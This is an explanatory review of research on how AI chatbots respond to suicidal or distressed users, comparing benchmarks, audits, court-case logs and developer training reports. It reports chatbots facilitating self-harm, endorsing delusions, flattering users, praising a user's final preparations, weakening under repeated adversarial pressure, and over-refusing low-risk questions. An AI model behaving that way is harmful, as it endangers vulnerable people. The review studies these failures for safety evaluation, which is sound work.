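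The 94.2% also leaves out the hardest questions, because it covers how the model behaved but not how severe the person's risk was. On the severity of suicide risk, clinicians agreed with each other 65.7% of the time, and the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time. Some of the items the 94.2% includes are very easy. The judge matched the clinicians on every item about clinical judgement, a dimension on which the 125 configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100.

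Vowels and colleagues also compared the simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and an AI called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But those conversations came from earlier studies that had excluded people at risk, so the researchers could compare only the simulated patients who were not at risk, and have not tested how realistic the suicidal ones are.

Overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0, with GPT-5.5 highest. The combined-risk score, which counts only clinical judgement and the exploration of risk, ranged from 52.4 to 96.1, with Claude Fable 5 highest. On the vignettes about suicide, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 96.4.

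Nearly all the variation in the combined-risk score comes from risk exploration, which means asking how immediate the danger is, what is adding to it and what might protect the person. The average risk exploration score was 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. Supportive language was consistently good, even in many lower-ranked configurations. Failing to ask about safety was also the most common serious fault in VERA-MH's conversations.

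Telling a model to act more like a therapist did not reliably fix this, and neither did letting it reason for longer. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether they had a therapeutic system prompt. The prompt raised the combined-risk score, where higher is better, in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37, for an average gain of 0.11 points. It helped some weak models a great deal, adding 17.9 points to the score of IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro, but it lowered the score of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super by 6.1 points in one setting.

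More reasoning raised the score in 9 of 30 pairs and lowered it in 21. The average loss was 0.58 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Some changes were larger, with Gemini 3.5 Flash gaining 4.6 points in one comparison and Grok 4.3 losing 4.6. The gains went mostly to weaker models, perhaps partly because a model that already scores 95 has little room to improve on this test. A developer who changes the prompt or the reasoning setting has to test the new combination, because results from another model don't apply to it.

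### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the model responds after detecting the danger. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own rubric, with nearly ten criteria on average, and the clinician weighted each criterion by its importance in that situation.

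A model's score for a conversation is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 20, 10 and 10, a reply that meets the first and one other scores 30/40, or 75%. A panel of three model judges votes on each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with each other.

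Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Reference answers prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%. This shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but it isn't a fair estimate of how a clinician would do in a live conversation, because the clinicians could see the rubric and most started from a language model's draft.

The models were better at avoiding bad responses than at offering help. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for avoiding moralising, but only 70.3% of those for directing people to suitable resources and 46.0% of those for de-escalating the situation.

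DistressBench found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action about resources that the clinician had specified. A model could name a crisis line and still fail because the clinician also wanted a particular safety step, so this figure does not measure how often models failed to refer people to help.

Rein and colleagues checked what was missing by reading 200 of these conversations with the models' names hidden. In 77% of them the model had named a crisis line or an emergency service, and in 94.5% it had offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, a model that had fully recognised a crisis left the person with no route to help in roughly one conversation in 50. That is still a serious failure, but its rate is far below the headline figure.

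The 2% applies only to the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis, about two-thirds of the total. Not all of the remaining third were missed crises. Clinicians disagreed about recognition more than any other part of the rubric, because some wanted the reply to name the person's distress while others accepted indirect signs of understanding.

To test why models leave these things out, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one that had failed a criterion and one that met it, and asked which was better to send. They then told the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the weight that models had lost, the model had not preferred the satisfactory reply at first but could identify it once it knew the criterion. For only 4% of the lost weight, the model could not tell the two replies apart.

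This suggests that the omissions come more from preference than from lack of ability, and developers can change preferences through training. But the evidence is indirect, because choosing between two finished replies is a different task from writing one. Style also affected the choice. Models preferred the satisfactory reply in 10% of cases, but in 34% when the researchers replaced it with one that another model had written. The researchers also leave open whether the clinicians' standard or the models' is better in such cases.

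Another weakness of the ranking is that longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a useful safety plan takes space, but a person in crisis may not read 747 words. Rein and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only weak evidence that their scores track clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

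### What happens as conversations go on

Most of these conversations are shorter than those in the court cases. Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

| Point in the conversation | Replies labelled safe, across models and requests |
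|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Sixth reply | 38–61% |
| 51st reply | 15–44% |

The requests were about medical advice and weapons, not self-harm, and the tests used three fairly small models that anyone can download. No human checked the classifier's labels. These percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how a leading chatbot would respond to a suicidal person.

According to the classifier, replies kept getting worse even in stretches where the simulated user's messages became less harmful. This suggests that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely, although the classifier may have rated some messages as less harmful only because their requests had become more indirect. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safety training can weaken in very long conversations.

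Weilnhammer and colleagues describe a gentler process that could have a similar result. A depressed user says everything is hopeless, and the chatbot replies that the feeling is understandable. The user feels understood and withdraws further from other people, and the chatbot accepts that too. Each reply might look kind to a judge who read only that reply.

In SIM-VAIL, the likelihood of a concerning reply depended on the combination of the user's condition and what the user wanted. Concerning replies to depressed users were especially likely when the user presented suffering as meaningful or admirable. For users prone to psychosis, such replies were more likely when the user sought emotional closeness with the chatbot. There were also trade-offs between kinds of risk in the chatbots' scores, so a developer who reduces one may increase another.

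DistressBench also includes 20 long conversations, each with about 40 exchanges between a human red-teamer and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The red-teamers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often sycophancy. As with other red-teaming, this result does not show how often violations occur with ordinary users.

K-Bench seems to conflict with this, since leading models kept very high scores over 20 turns. But its simulated patients were not trying to get unsafe replies through repeated pressure. Conversation length may do little damage by itself but a great deal when the user keeps pushing in a harmful direction. In DistressBench, conversations with several user messages scored 68.5% and those with one scored 74.2%. This comparison can't settle the question, because the two groups used different conversations and rubrics, and nearly all the longer conversations had only three user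 messages.

### Why the scores disagree

The simplest reason for the disagreement is that researchers count different things as failure. In DistressBench, the same replies produce very different results under different definitions.

| Definition of success | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Share of all weighted criteria | 88.4% | 71.4% |
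| Share of conversations in which the reply met every criterion | 40.4% | 2.3% |

The drop in the last row comes mostly from requiring a model to meet every criterion in the same conversation. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, and the chances are independent, it will meet all ten in about 35% of conversations (0.9¹⁰). A newspaper could accurately report either that this model meets 90% of the criteria on average or that it misses at least one in nearly two-thirds of conversations.

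The 2.3% is also partly due to how the rubrics were written. The language model that drafted them included a criterion about safety disclaimers in every one, and the median model met that criterion only about 8% of the time. A reply without the disclaimer can't get a perfect score, however good the rest of it is.

At the strict extreme, *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in eight models acting as counsellors and found them in 91% to 99.7% of attempts. The test covers harms in counselling generally, not suicide in particular. It counts a conversation as a failure if a judge rates its severity at 2 or above on a five-point scale, and it can revise an unsuccessful attempt several times. If each try had a 40% chance of finding a failure, five independent tries would find at least one 92% of the time. A score like this shows that a determined search will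 find a failure, and a model with such a score could still get 95 on K-Bench.

Scores also depend on how much of the conversation counts. DistressBench scores only the last reply, on the reasoning that this is what the user is left with. In about a fifth of the longer conversations where the final reply left out a required source of help, the model had offered one earlier. If every reply had counted, models would have met an additional 13.5% of the criteria. K-Bench is more lenient in this respect, because it gives a model up to 20 turns to ask the right questions. It also doesn't score steps that the conversation never reached, such as making a safety plan.

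Scoring whole conversations can also make a test harder if a single bad reply fails the conversation. A model that responds appropriately 99% of the time would complete only 82% of 20-reply conversations without a mistake, assuming its replies are independent. This is why a model's multi-turn appropriate response rate can be much lower than its single-turn score.

Results also depend on how plainly the user expresses the danger. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* reports that chatbots reliably referred users to help when the users stated suicidal thoughts outright. The company Mpathic tested less obvious cases on six models with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, which 50 clinicians helped design. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the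 risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

Severity, unlike subtlety, made little difference to how well models responded. In K-Bench, the average overall score was 96.8 for low-risk cases and 96.4 for imminent danger. In DistressBench, the average score stayed between 70.0% and 71.9% whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) is designed to isolate the effect of subtlety by changing how strong the warning signs are and keeping everything else the same. A simulated young person sends the same 25 messages about everyday tasks in every conversation, and a few carry signs of psychosis at low, medium or high strength. The fixed script allows a clean comparison, but the simulated user can't react to a good or bad answer.

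Tests can differ just as much in subject matter. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts, partly because most earlier tests had focused on emergencies. The test includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, so a model could raise its score without getting better at responding to suicidal users.

Some researchers test a model through its programming interface, and others test the app that people use. K-Bench and DistressBench use programming interfaces, so they miss any memory, helpline banner or human reviewer that the app adds. Transluce compared the two with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that, apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer.

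That finding is hard to reconcile with the repeat of the RAND test, in which the apps were much more cautious than the programming interfaces about very-high-risk questions. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different kinds of requests. An app's safeguards can easily catch a single blunt question, but Transluce's users often revealed their situation over many messages or asked for help with a piece of writing. An app could improve a great deal on blunt questions and hardly at all on these less direct requests.

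Even through a programming interface, researchers can't always test a model without a content filter. One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations because of such a filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues gave each empty reply a score of zero, whereas a test that treated refusal as the safe response would have given each one full marks.

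## Do test results predict what happens in real use?

*Beyond Simulations*, a January 2026 paper, compares a chatbot's results on four published tests with an audit of 20,000 of its real conversations. The chatbot, Ash, gave harmful responses 6.2% of the time on one test, while the audit put its failure rate at 0.38%. The test figure is about sixteen times higher, largely because the two figures count different kinds of failure in different kinds of conversation.

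Slingshot AI, the American company that makes Ash for mental health support, ran the study and employs four of its six authors. The company has an interest in a low number. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, which are private, but the researchers describe their method in enough detail for readers to understand what the numbers mean.

### The four tests

The researchers also tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the tests were too easy to separate the models, which all scored close to 100%. One consists of plainly unsafe requests, and the other of attempts over several messages to talk a model out of refusing.

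On the third test, RAND's 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 60% of the time. This doesn't show that Ash is safer, because it directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians rated as very low risk. When the researchers asked for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 for GPT-5.2. The researchers accept that Ash may be avoiding the subject.

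The 6.2% comes from the fourth test, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, designed. It has ten prompts each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use. The general-purpose models gave harmful responses 17% to 52% of the time. Nearly all of Ash's harmful responses were about eating disorders or substance use. On suicide and self-harm, its rate was 0.4%, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 44% for GPT-5.1.

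A single follow-up message meant to overcome a refusal raised Ash's failure rate on suicide and self-harm from 0.4% to 10%, about the same as Gemini's. So whether this test overstates the danger in real use depends heavily on how often users press a chatbot after it refuses.

### What the 0.38% is a share of

For the audit, the researchers randomly drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A model judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For the September sample, one positive check was enough to flag a conversation. This produced too many false alarms for the clinicians to review, so the researchers required three for the December sample. The judge flagged 800 conversations in total.

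Ash's safety classifier, which triggers a banner with crisis resources, had already detected 456 of these. Two psychologists reviewed the other 344, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash had directed the user to crisis resources in its replies. In the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent, the user received neither the banner nor a referral. The researchers call these end-to-end false negatives because every layer of protection failed.

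The same three failures produce very different rates, depending on what they are divided by.

| Three failures as a share of | Rate | Problem with this rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | In most of them, nobody was at risk |
| The 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% | Many were false alarms |
| The 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 3.75% | It leaves out the cases the classifier caught |
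| About 200 conversations with real risk | 1.5% | The 200 is a rough estimate |

The published figure is the second one. The last is closest to what a person at risk would want to know, but the audit can't measure it directly because clinicians didn't review the 456 conversations the classifier detected. The estimate of 200 comes from a separate random sample of 600 conversations. Clinicians who couldn't see the automated results found signs of risk in six of them, or 1%. With so few cases, the true number among the 20,000 could be anywhere from the 80 already confirmed to about 430, so the three known failures would be between 0.7% and 3.75% of the conversations with real risk.

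The judge may also have missed some failures. Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the American National Institute of Mental Health, makes this point in *Chatbot Safety*, although he finds the results reassuring overall.

The random sample of 600 conversations is the best check on unflagged failures, and it contained none. The researchers correctly conclude that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations are likely to end in such a failure. However, only six of the 600 involved any risk for Ash to miss. Ash got all six right, but the failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 39%, because a chatbot that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The true rate is probably far lower, but six conversations are too few to show it.

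### Why Ash did worse on the test

The test and the audit used different definitions of failure. A response failed the test if it contained potentially harmful content, whereas a conversation failed the audit if the user showed signs of risk and received no crisis resources. A conversation in which Ash gave a helpline number and then said something harmful would have passed the audit.

Every test prompt was also about a dangerous subject, whereas only about 1% of Ash's real conversations showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers also tested the model without its classifier, its banner or the closer monitoring that follows a confirmed risk. In real use, these layers made up for each other's mistakes. The classifier missed all 80 confirmed cases, but the model caught 77 of them.

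One user invented a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not respond, but the model recognised it and offered crisis resources. Test designers are unlikely to think of such a code, which is a good reason to study real conversations too.

The audit's result may not apply to general chatbots. Slingshot trained Ash on psychotherapy data, and people use it expecting to talk about their feelings, so it can treat almost any message as part of a conversation about mental health. ChatGPT has to detect the same danger among requests for recipes and computer code. The audit included no general-purpose chatbots, so the study doesn't show how the test results of 17% to 52% relate to those models' behaviour in use.

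### Starting from people who came to harm

A random sample contains very few of the worst conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led team (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looked for them directly by collecting the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. The logs contain more than 391,000 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

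The logs are mainly evidence about delusions, which all 19 users showed signs of. Only 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two researchers checked each by hand. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

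The 9.9% can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed. It is also imprecise, because a language model labelled the chatbot's replies and its labels matched those of human readers on 77.9% of a sample of messages. A few of the seven could be wrong, or others could have been missed. Still, the logs show that chatbots have given harmful replies about suicide to people who were not testing them.

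*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models would respond in the same situations, using 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each from 18 of these users. After each user message, the researchers asked a new model to write the next reply. Anthropic also uses this method, called prefilling. The researchers then discarded the new reply and continued with the original conversation, so the test can't show whether the new model would have let the conversation go so far.

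Of the 16 behaviours the researchers scored, two concern self-harm.

| Model | Replies that facilitated self-harm | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.0% | 37.4% |

The first column is based on 21 histories from five people, and the second on 40 histories from six. The researchers chose those 40 histories because the original chatbot had discouraged self-harm somewhere in them, yet it did so in only 28% of its replies. A good listener wouldn't repeat the same warning in every message, so the 30% of GPT-5.4's replies that didn't discourage self-harm aren't necessarily all failures, although the researchers describe them that way.

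A chatbot's results on self-harm don't show how it responds to delusions. Claude Opus 4.7 never facilitated self-harm in this test, but it endorsed a delusion in 12.3% of the replies scored for that behaviour. GPT-5.4 endorsed one in 1.2% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%.

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, it facilitated self-harm less than half as often. One likely reason is that the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. A model's replies vary, so a second attempt at these will usually look better. The original app may also have given the model instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. If so, the test understates how often the app gave harmful replies.

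Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took a third approach in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They began with 18 reported cases of harm, three of them classed as suicide cases. Some of the reports rest on families' allegations. GPT-5 turned each case into 120 scenarios with people of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote the user's messages in advance. In the suicide scenarios, the messages progressed from pain and hopelessness to readiness to act. Four models replied, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither.

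In the suicide scenarios, 65.9% of the replies that weren't neutral improved the situation and 34.1% made it worse. For psychosis, the split was almost even. The four models differed greatly on suicide. GPT-5 improved the situation in 91.9% of its replies, while Euryale, a model popular for role play, made it worse in 58.7%. The average gives these two models equal weight, so it doesn't describe what a typical user would experience.

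GPT-5-mini's labels are predictions, not observations of real people getting better or worse. The researchers gave the model each scenario's expected ending, which may have made it rate replies more harshly. They didn't give it the earlier conversation.

The study is more useful for showing where models fail. Across all six kinds of harm, GPT-5 improved the situation in 76.4% of its replies at the earliest stage of distress and 89.4% at the third. Early signs were harder to recognise, but models could also miss later ones. At the last stage of one suicide scenario, the user described putting their affairs in order, and Google's Gemma 3 praised this as practical and brave.

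### Errors in both directions

A deliberately hard test overstates how often a chatbot fails on average, because it contains far more difficult conversations than real use does. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of difficult conversations with people at risk and 0.5% of the others, and that one conversation in 200 is difficult. Its overall failure rate is

(0.005 × 0.40) + (0.995 × 0.005) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

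A test made up only of the difficult conversations would give a failure rate of 40%, more than 50 times the true average. It would still be worth running, because those conversations are only 0.5% of the total but produce 29% of the failures. To turn a test score into a prediction, a developer needs data from real use on how common each kind of conversation is. Even Transluce's percentages, which draw on patterns from real chats, don't estimate how often failures occur in use, because many of its simulated users were designed to be difficult.

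Short or explicit tests make the opposite error, because they miss failures that build up over weeks. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with only the short history, and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. The comparison is weak evidence about self-harm because it uses conversations from at most six people, and not all of those had 350 earlier messages to add. But it fits what OpenAI has acknowledged about very long conversations.

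The number of conversations matters as well as their length. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000, a person who has 200 conversations with it has about an 18% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). This assumes failures are independent. In practice they probably cluster among certain users, so fewer people would experience a failure, but some would experience many.

Auditing real conversations doesn't automatically solve this problem. The researchers who audited Ash scored each conversation separately. Someone could return every night for a month, feeling worse and receiving a helpline number each time, and be counted as 30 successes. Several users in the Stanford logs went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, and Moore and colleagues suggest that phone numbers alone may not work for everyone. An audit would have to follow the same people over time to find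 this kind of failure.

### Does a safe response help the person?

One of Ash's three failures may have turned out well for the user. The user wrote about an urge to self-harm, and Ash talked it through with them without mentioning crisis resources. They then left feedback saying the urge had gone away. They had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. The feedback can't show what would have happened without Ash. But the researchers know even less about the 77 successes, because they didn't check whether any of those users contacted the services they were offered.

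Evidence from other online services suggests that many people don't use the crisis services they are shown. Koko, an app where people support each other anonymously, automatically lists crisis services for users whose posts suggest danger. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* studied people who joined in 2017 and found that only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use these services.

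The trial also tested a way to improve this by giving half the users a short extra exchange that asked what was putting them off and corrected common fears, such as that a call would bring the police. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, typically about 11 hours later, this exchange was associated with 23% more use of crisis services. But only 41.3% answered, and the researchers relied on self-reports. Puzzlingly, 40.7% of the respondents who had said Koko was wrong to think they were in crisis reported using a crisis service anyway. Some may have been hiding how bad things were, as the researchers suspect, or may have counted looking at a link as using a service.

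People who look for help online often stop before making contact. Van der Burgt reports in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website, and 70% score high. Fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

ResourceBot is an automated tool that encourages people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. In the follow-up survey for *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, no participant reported using a crisis service. The most common reason for not using one, given in 46% of 165 responses, was that participants didn't think it would help. In separate daily surveys, three participants each reported using a service once.

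People may be more likely to act on a referral from another person than on one from a chatbot. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers to an American crisis line who were referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. These people had already sought help by calling, and many already had support. The rate was 76.7% among callers who were in treatment and 26.1% among those who were not. Someone who has told only a chatbot is more like the callers who were not in treatment.

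These studies measured different things, from stated intentions to page visits, so their results can't be averaged. They do show that giving someone a crisis line number doesn't mean they will get help. A referral is still worth giving because it takes little effort and some people use it, but it isn't always harmless. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None had contacted a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

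Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, also describe a study in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal patients. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even when suicide experts considered them inappropriate. AI models that grade chatbots' test answers could make the same mistake, and a chatbot could then raise its score by sounding warmer without becoming more helpful.

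The most important question is whether changing a chatbot's behaviour changes how many people harm themselves. Zuromski and colleagues report that no study has followed young people over time to find out how chatbots affect their suicide risk or whether they seek help or treatment. OpenAI has estimated how much its changes reduced unsatisfactory ChatGPT replies in live traffic, but that estimate doesn't measure what happened to the people who read them.

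A randomised trial could address this with a feasible number of people. If one user in 1,000 would attempt suicide during the trial, and a better model would cut that by a fifth, a trial with about 350,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has far more users than that, and Koko has already shown that a company can randomly assign users to different versions of a live service. It would be much harder to follow users up with their consent, and to justify giving half of them a version that the researchers expect to be less safe.

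## How much does training improve a model's responses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements in how their models reply to people at risk. Failures on most of their self-harm tests fell by 44% to 86% from one model to the next. But both companies were testing their own models, and they had changed other things besides the training. In a smaller experiment that changed only the training, the model came to refuse dangerous requests and refer people to help almost every time, but its replies fitted the person's situation less well.

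### How the training works

The simplest method is fine-tuning on example answers. Clinicians or other writers compose a good reply to each of many messages, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those replies. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the example reply, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training adjusts the model to make the right token more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

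L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the user's message, yₜ is the token at position t in the example reply, and N is the number of tokens in the reply. A token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the model gave it only 1%. The training therefore changes the model most where the example differs from what the model would have written.

The loss gives every token the same weight, so a wrong digit in a helpline number may increase it no more than an unusual conjunction does. The model is also trained only to continue good replies, so it gets no training in recovering from its own bad ones, which is the skill that prefilled tests measure.

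In reinforcement learning, the model replies to the same message several times, a rater scores the replies, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely, and has little effect on the other two.

People can't rate millions of replies, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict what people would choose. It gives each reply a score r. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is then

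1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A one-point lead means that about 73% of people would prefer reply A, and a two-point lead means that about 88% would. Developers can also have a language model rate the replies against a written rubric.

Reinforcement learning should be good at correcting omissions, such as not asking whether someone is safe. A model that asks some of the time can learn to ask more often, and DistressBench found that models could usually recognise the better reply once they were given the criterion. But the model learns only what the rater rewards, so it will also pick up any bias the rater has towards warm replies.

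Developers also have to decide how to score a reply when only part of the request is dangerous. If training rewards every refusal equally, a curt refusal scores as well as a kind one. For GPT-5, OpenAI used an approach called safe completion, in which the model refuses only the unsafe part of a request. This approach requires scoring curt and kind refusals differently.

Suppose a rater scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and training uses the product of the two scores as the reward. A reply that contains dangerous information scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might get a reward of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. A reply that withholds the information, asks whether the person is safe and offers support might get 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

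### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5 from 15 August, with one it had trained to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, explaining what makes a conversation sensitive and what good and bad replies look like. It used them to train the model and to measure its progress.

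OpenAI then ran both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of them and the October version in 91%. Failures fell from 23 to 9 in every 100, a drop of about 61%. With this many conversations, the margin of error on each score is under three percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

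OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two narrower tests, which check only whether a reply contains content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Test | August version | October version | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour in difficult self-harm conversations | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| No forbidden content, self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| No forbidden content, self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

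On a further test, which combined text with images, both versions scored 99.4% for self-harm, so there was little left to improve.

OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The choice also favours a new model, which will tend to do better on cases selected because an older one failed them, even if the two are equally good overall.

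The shared guides are another reason for caution. If a guide omits something that matters to a person in crisis, the model won't be trained on it and the grader won't check for it. The scores for OpenAI's two newer targets suggest that this could matter. In the automated grading, failures fell by about 89% in conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and by 94% in those involving emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found reductions of only 39% and 42%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the automated comparison used the August GPT-5 as its baseline.

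For suicide and self-harm, the clinicians' result was closer to the grader's. In a comparison based on 630 items, the clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind this percentage.

Disagreement among the clinicians may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random. Two clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time, which is within the 71–77% range that OpenAI reported. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%. This doesn't apply if the clinicians disagreed because they held different standards, since there would then be no single true rate.

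OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its standards for self-harm conversations became 65% less common in real use. The new model's training alone may have achieved a much smaller reduction, because the figure also includes the effects of other safeguards. For example, OpenAI had started to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

A percentage reduction also isn't enough to work out how many people still receive bad replies. If 10% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had received bad replies before the changes, a 65% reduction would lower the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% had, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200. OpenAI hasn't said what the starting rate was.

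OpenAI tested long conversations separately, using realistic scenarios in which it expected failures, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. It didn't say whether this was a percentage of replies or of conversations. If it was of replies, and mistakes are independent, a 95% rate would mean that about 36% of 20-reply conversations had no mistakes.

The two versions of GPT-5 are only seven weeks apart, so this is a cleaner comparison than most. But the model also changed in other ways. Its score on requests about nonviolent crime rose from 72% to 80%, and its rate of false answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training, or the training on distress may have affected unrelated subjects.

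### Do outside tests agree?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group whose prompts the Ash researchers later used, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-5. It sent 120 prompts on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful responses and to continue risky conversations. The 99% in the headline appears to refer to continuing the conversation, which is very different from encouraging self-harm, because a chatbot that asks a suicidal person a follow-up question is also continuing the conversation.

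CCDH published its findings on 14 October, 11 days after the update, so it probably tested the August version. If so, its results don't contradict the improvement that OpenAI measured between August and October, but they suggest that part of it may have reversed a decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Such a decline wouldn't affect the clinicians' 52%, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o directly.

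CCDH blames safe completion, which it considers less effective than the earlier refusals at preventing unsafe replies, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). CCDH's test can't establish this, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than how they refuse. The explanation is still plausible, because a model that tries to help with part of a dangerous request has more chances to say something harmful.

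Later results from the same prompts are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's scores. GPT-5.1 had a 44% failure rate on suicide and self-harm in the Ash study, while a closely related model had a 9% failure rate in OpenAI's own test. The Ash researchers tested the model outside ChatGPT and defined failure differently, which may explain part of the gap.

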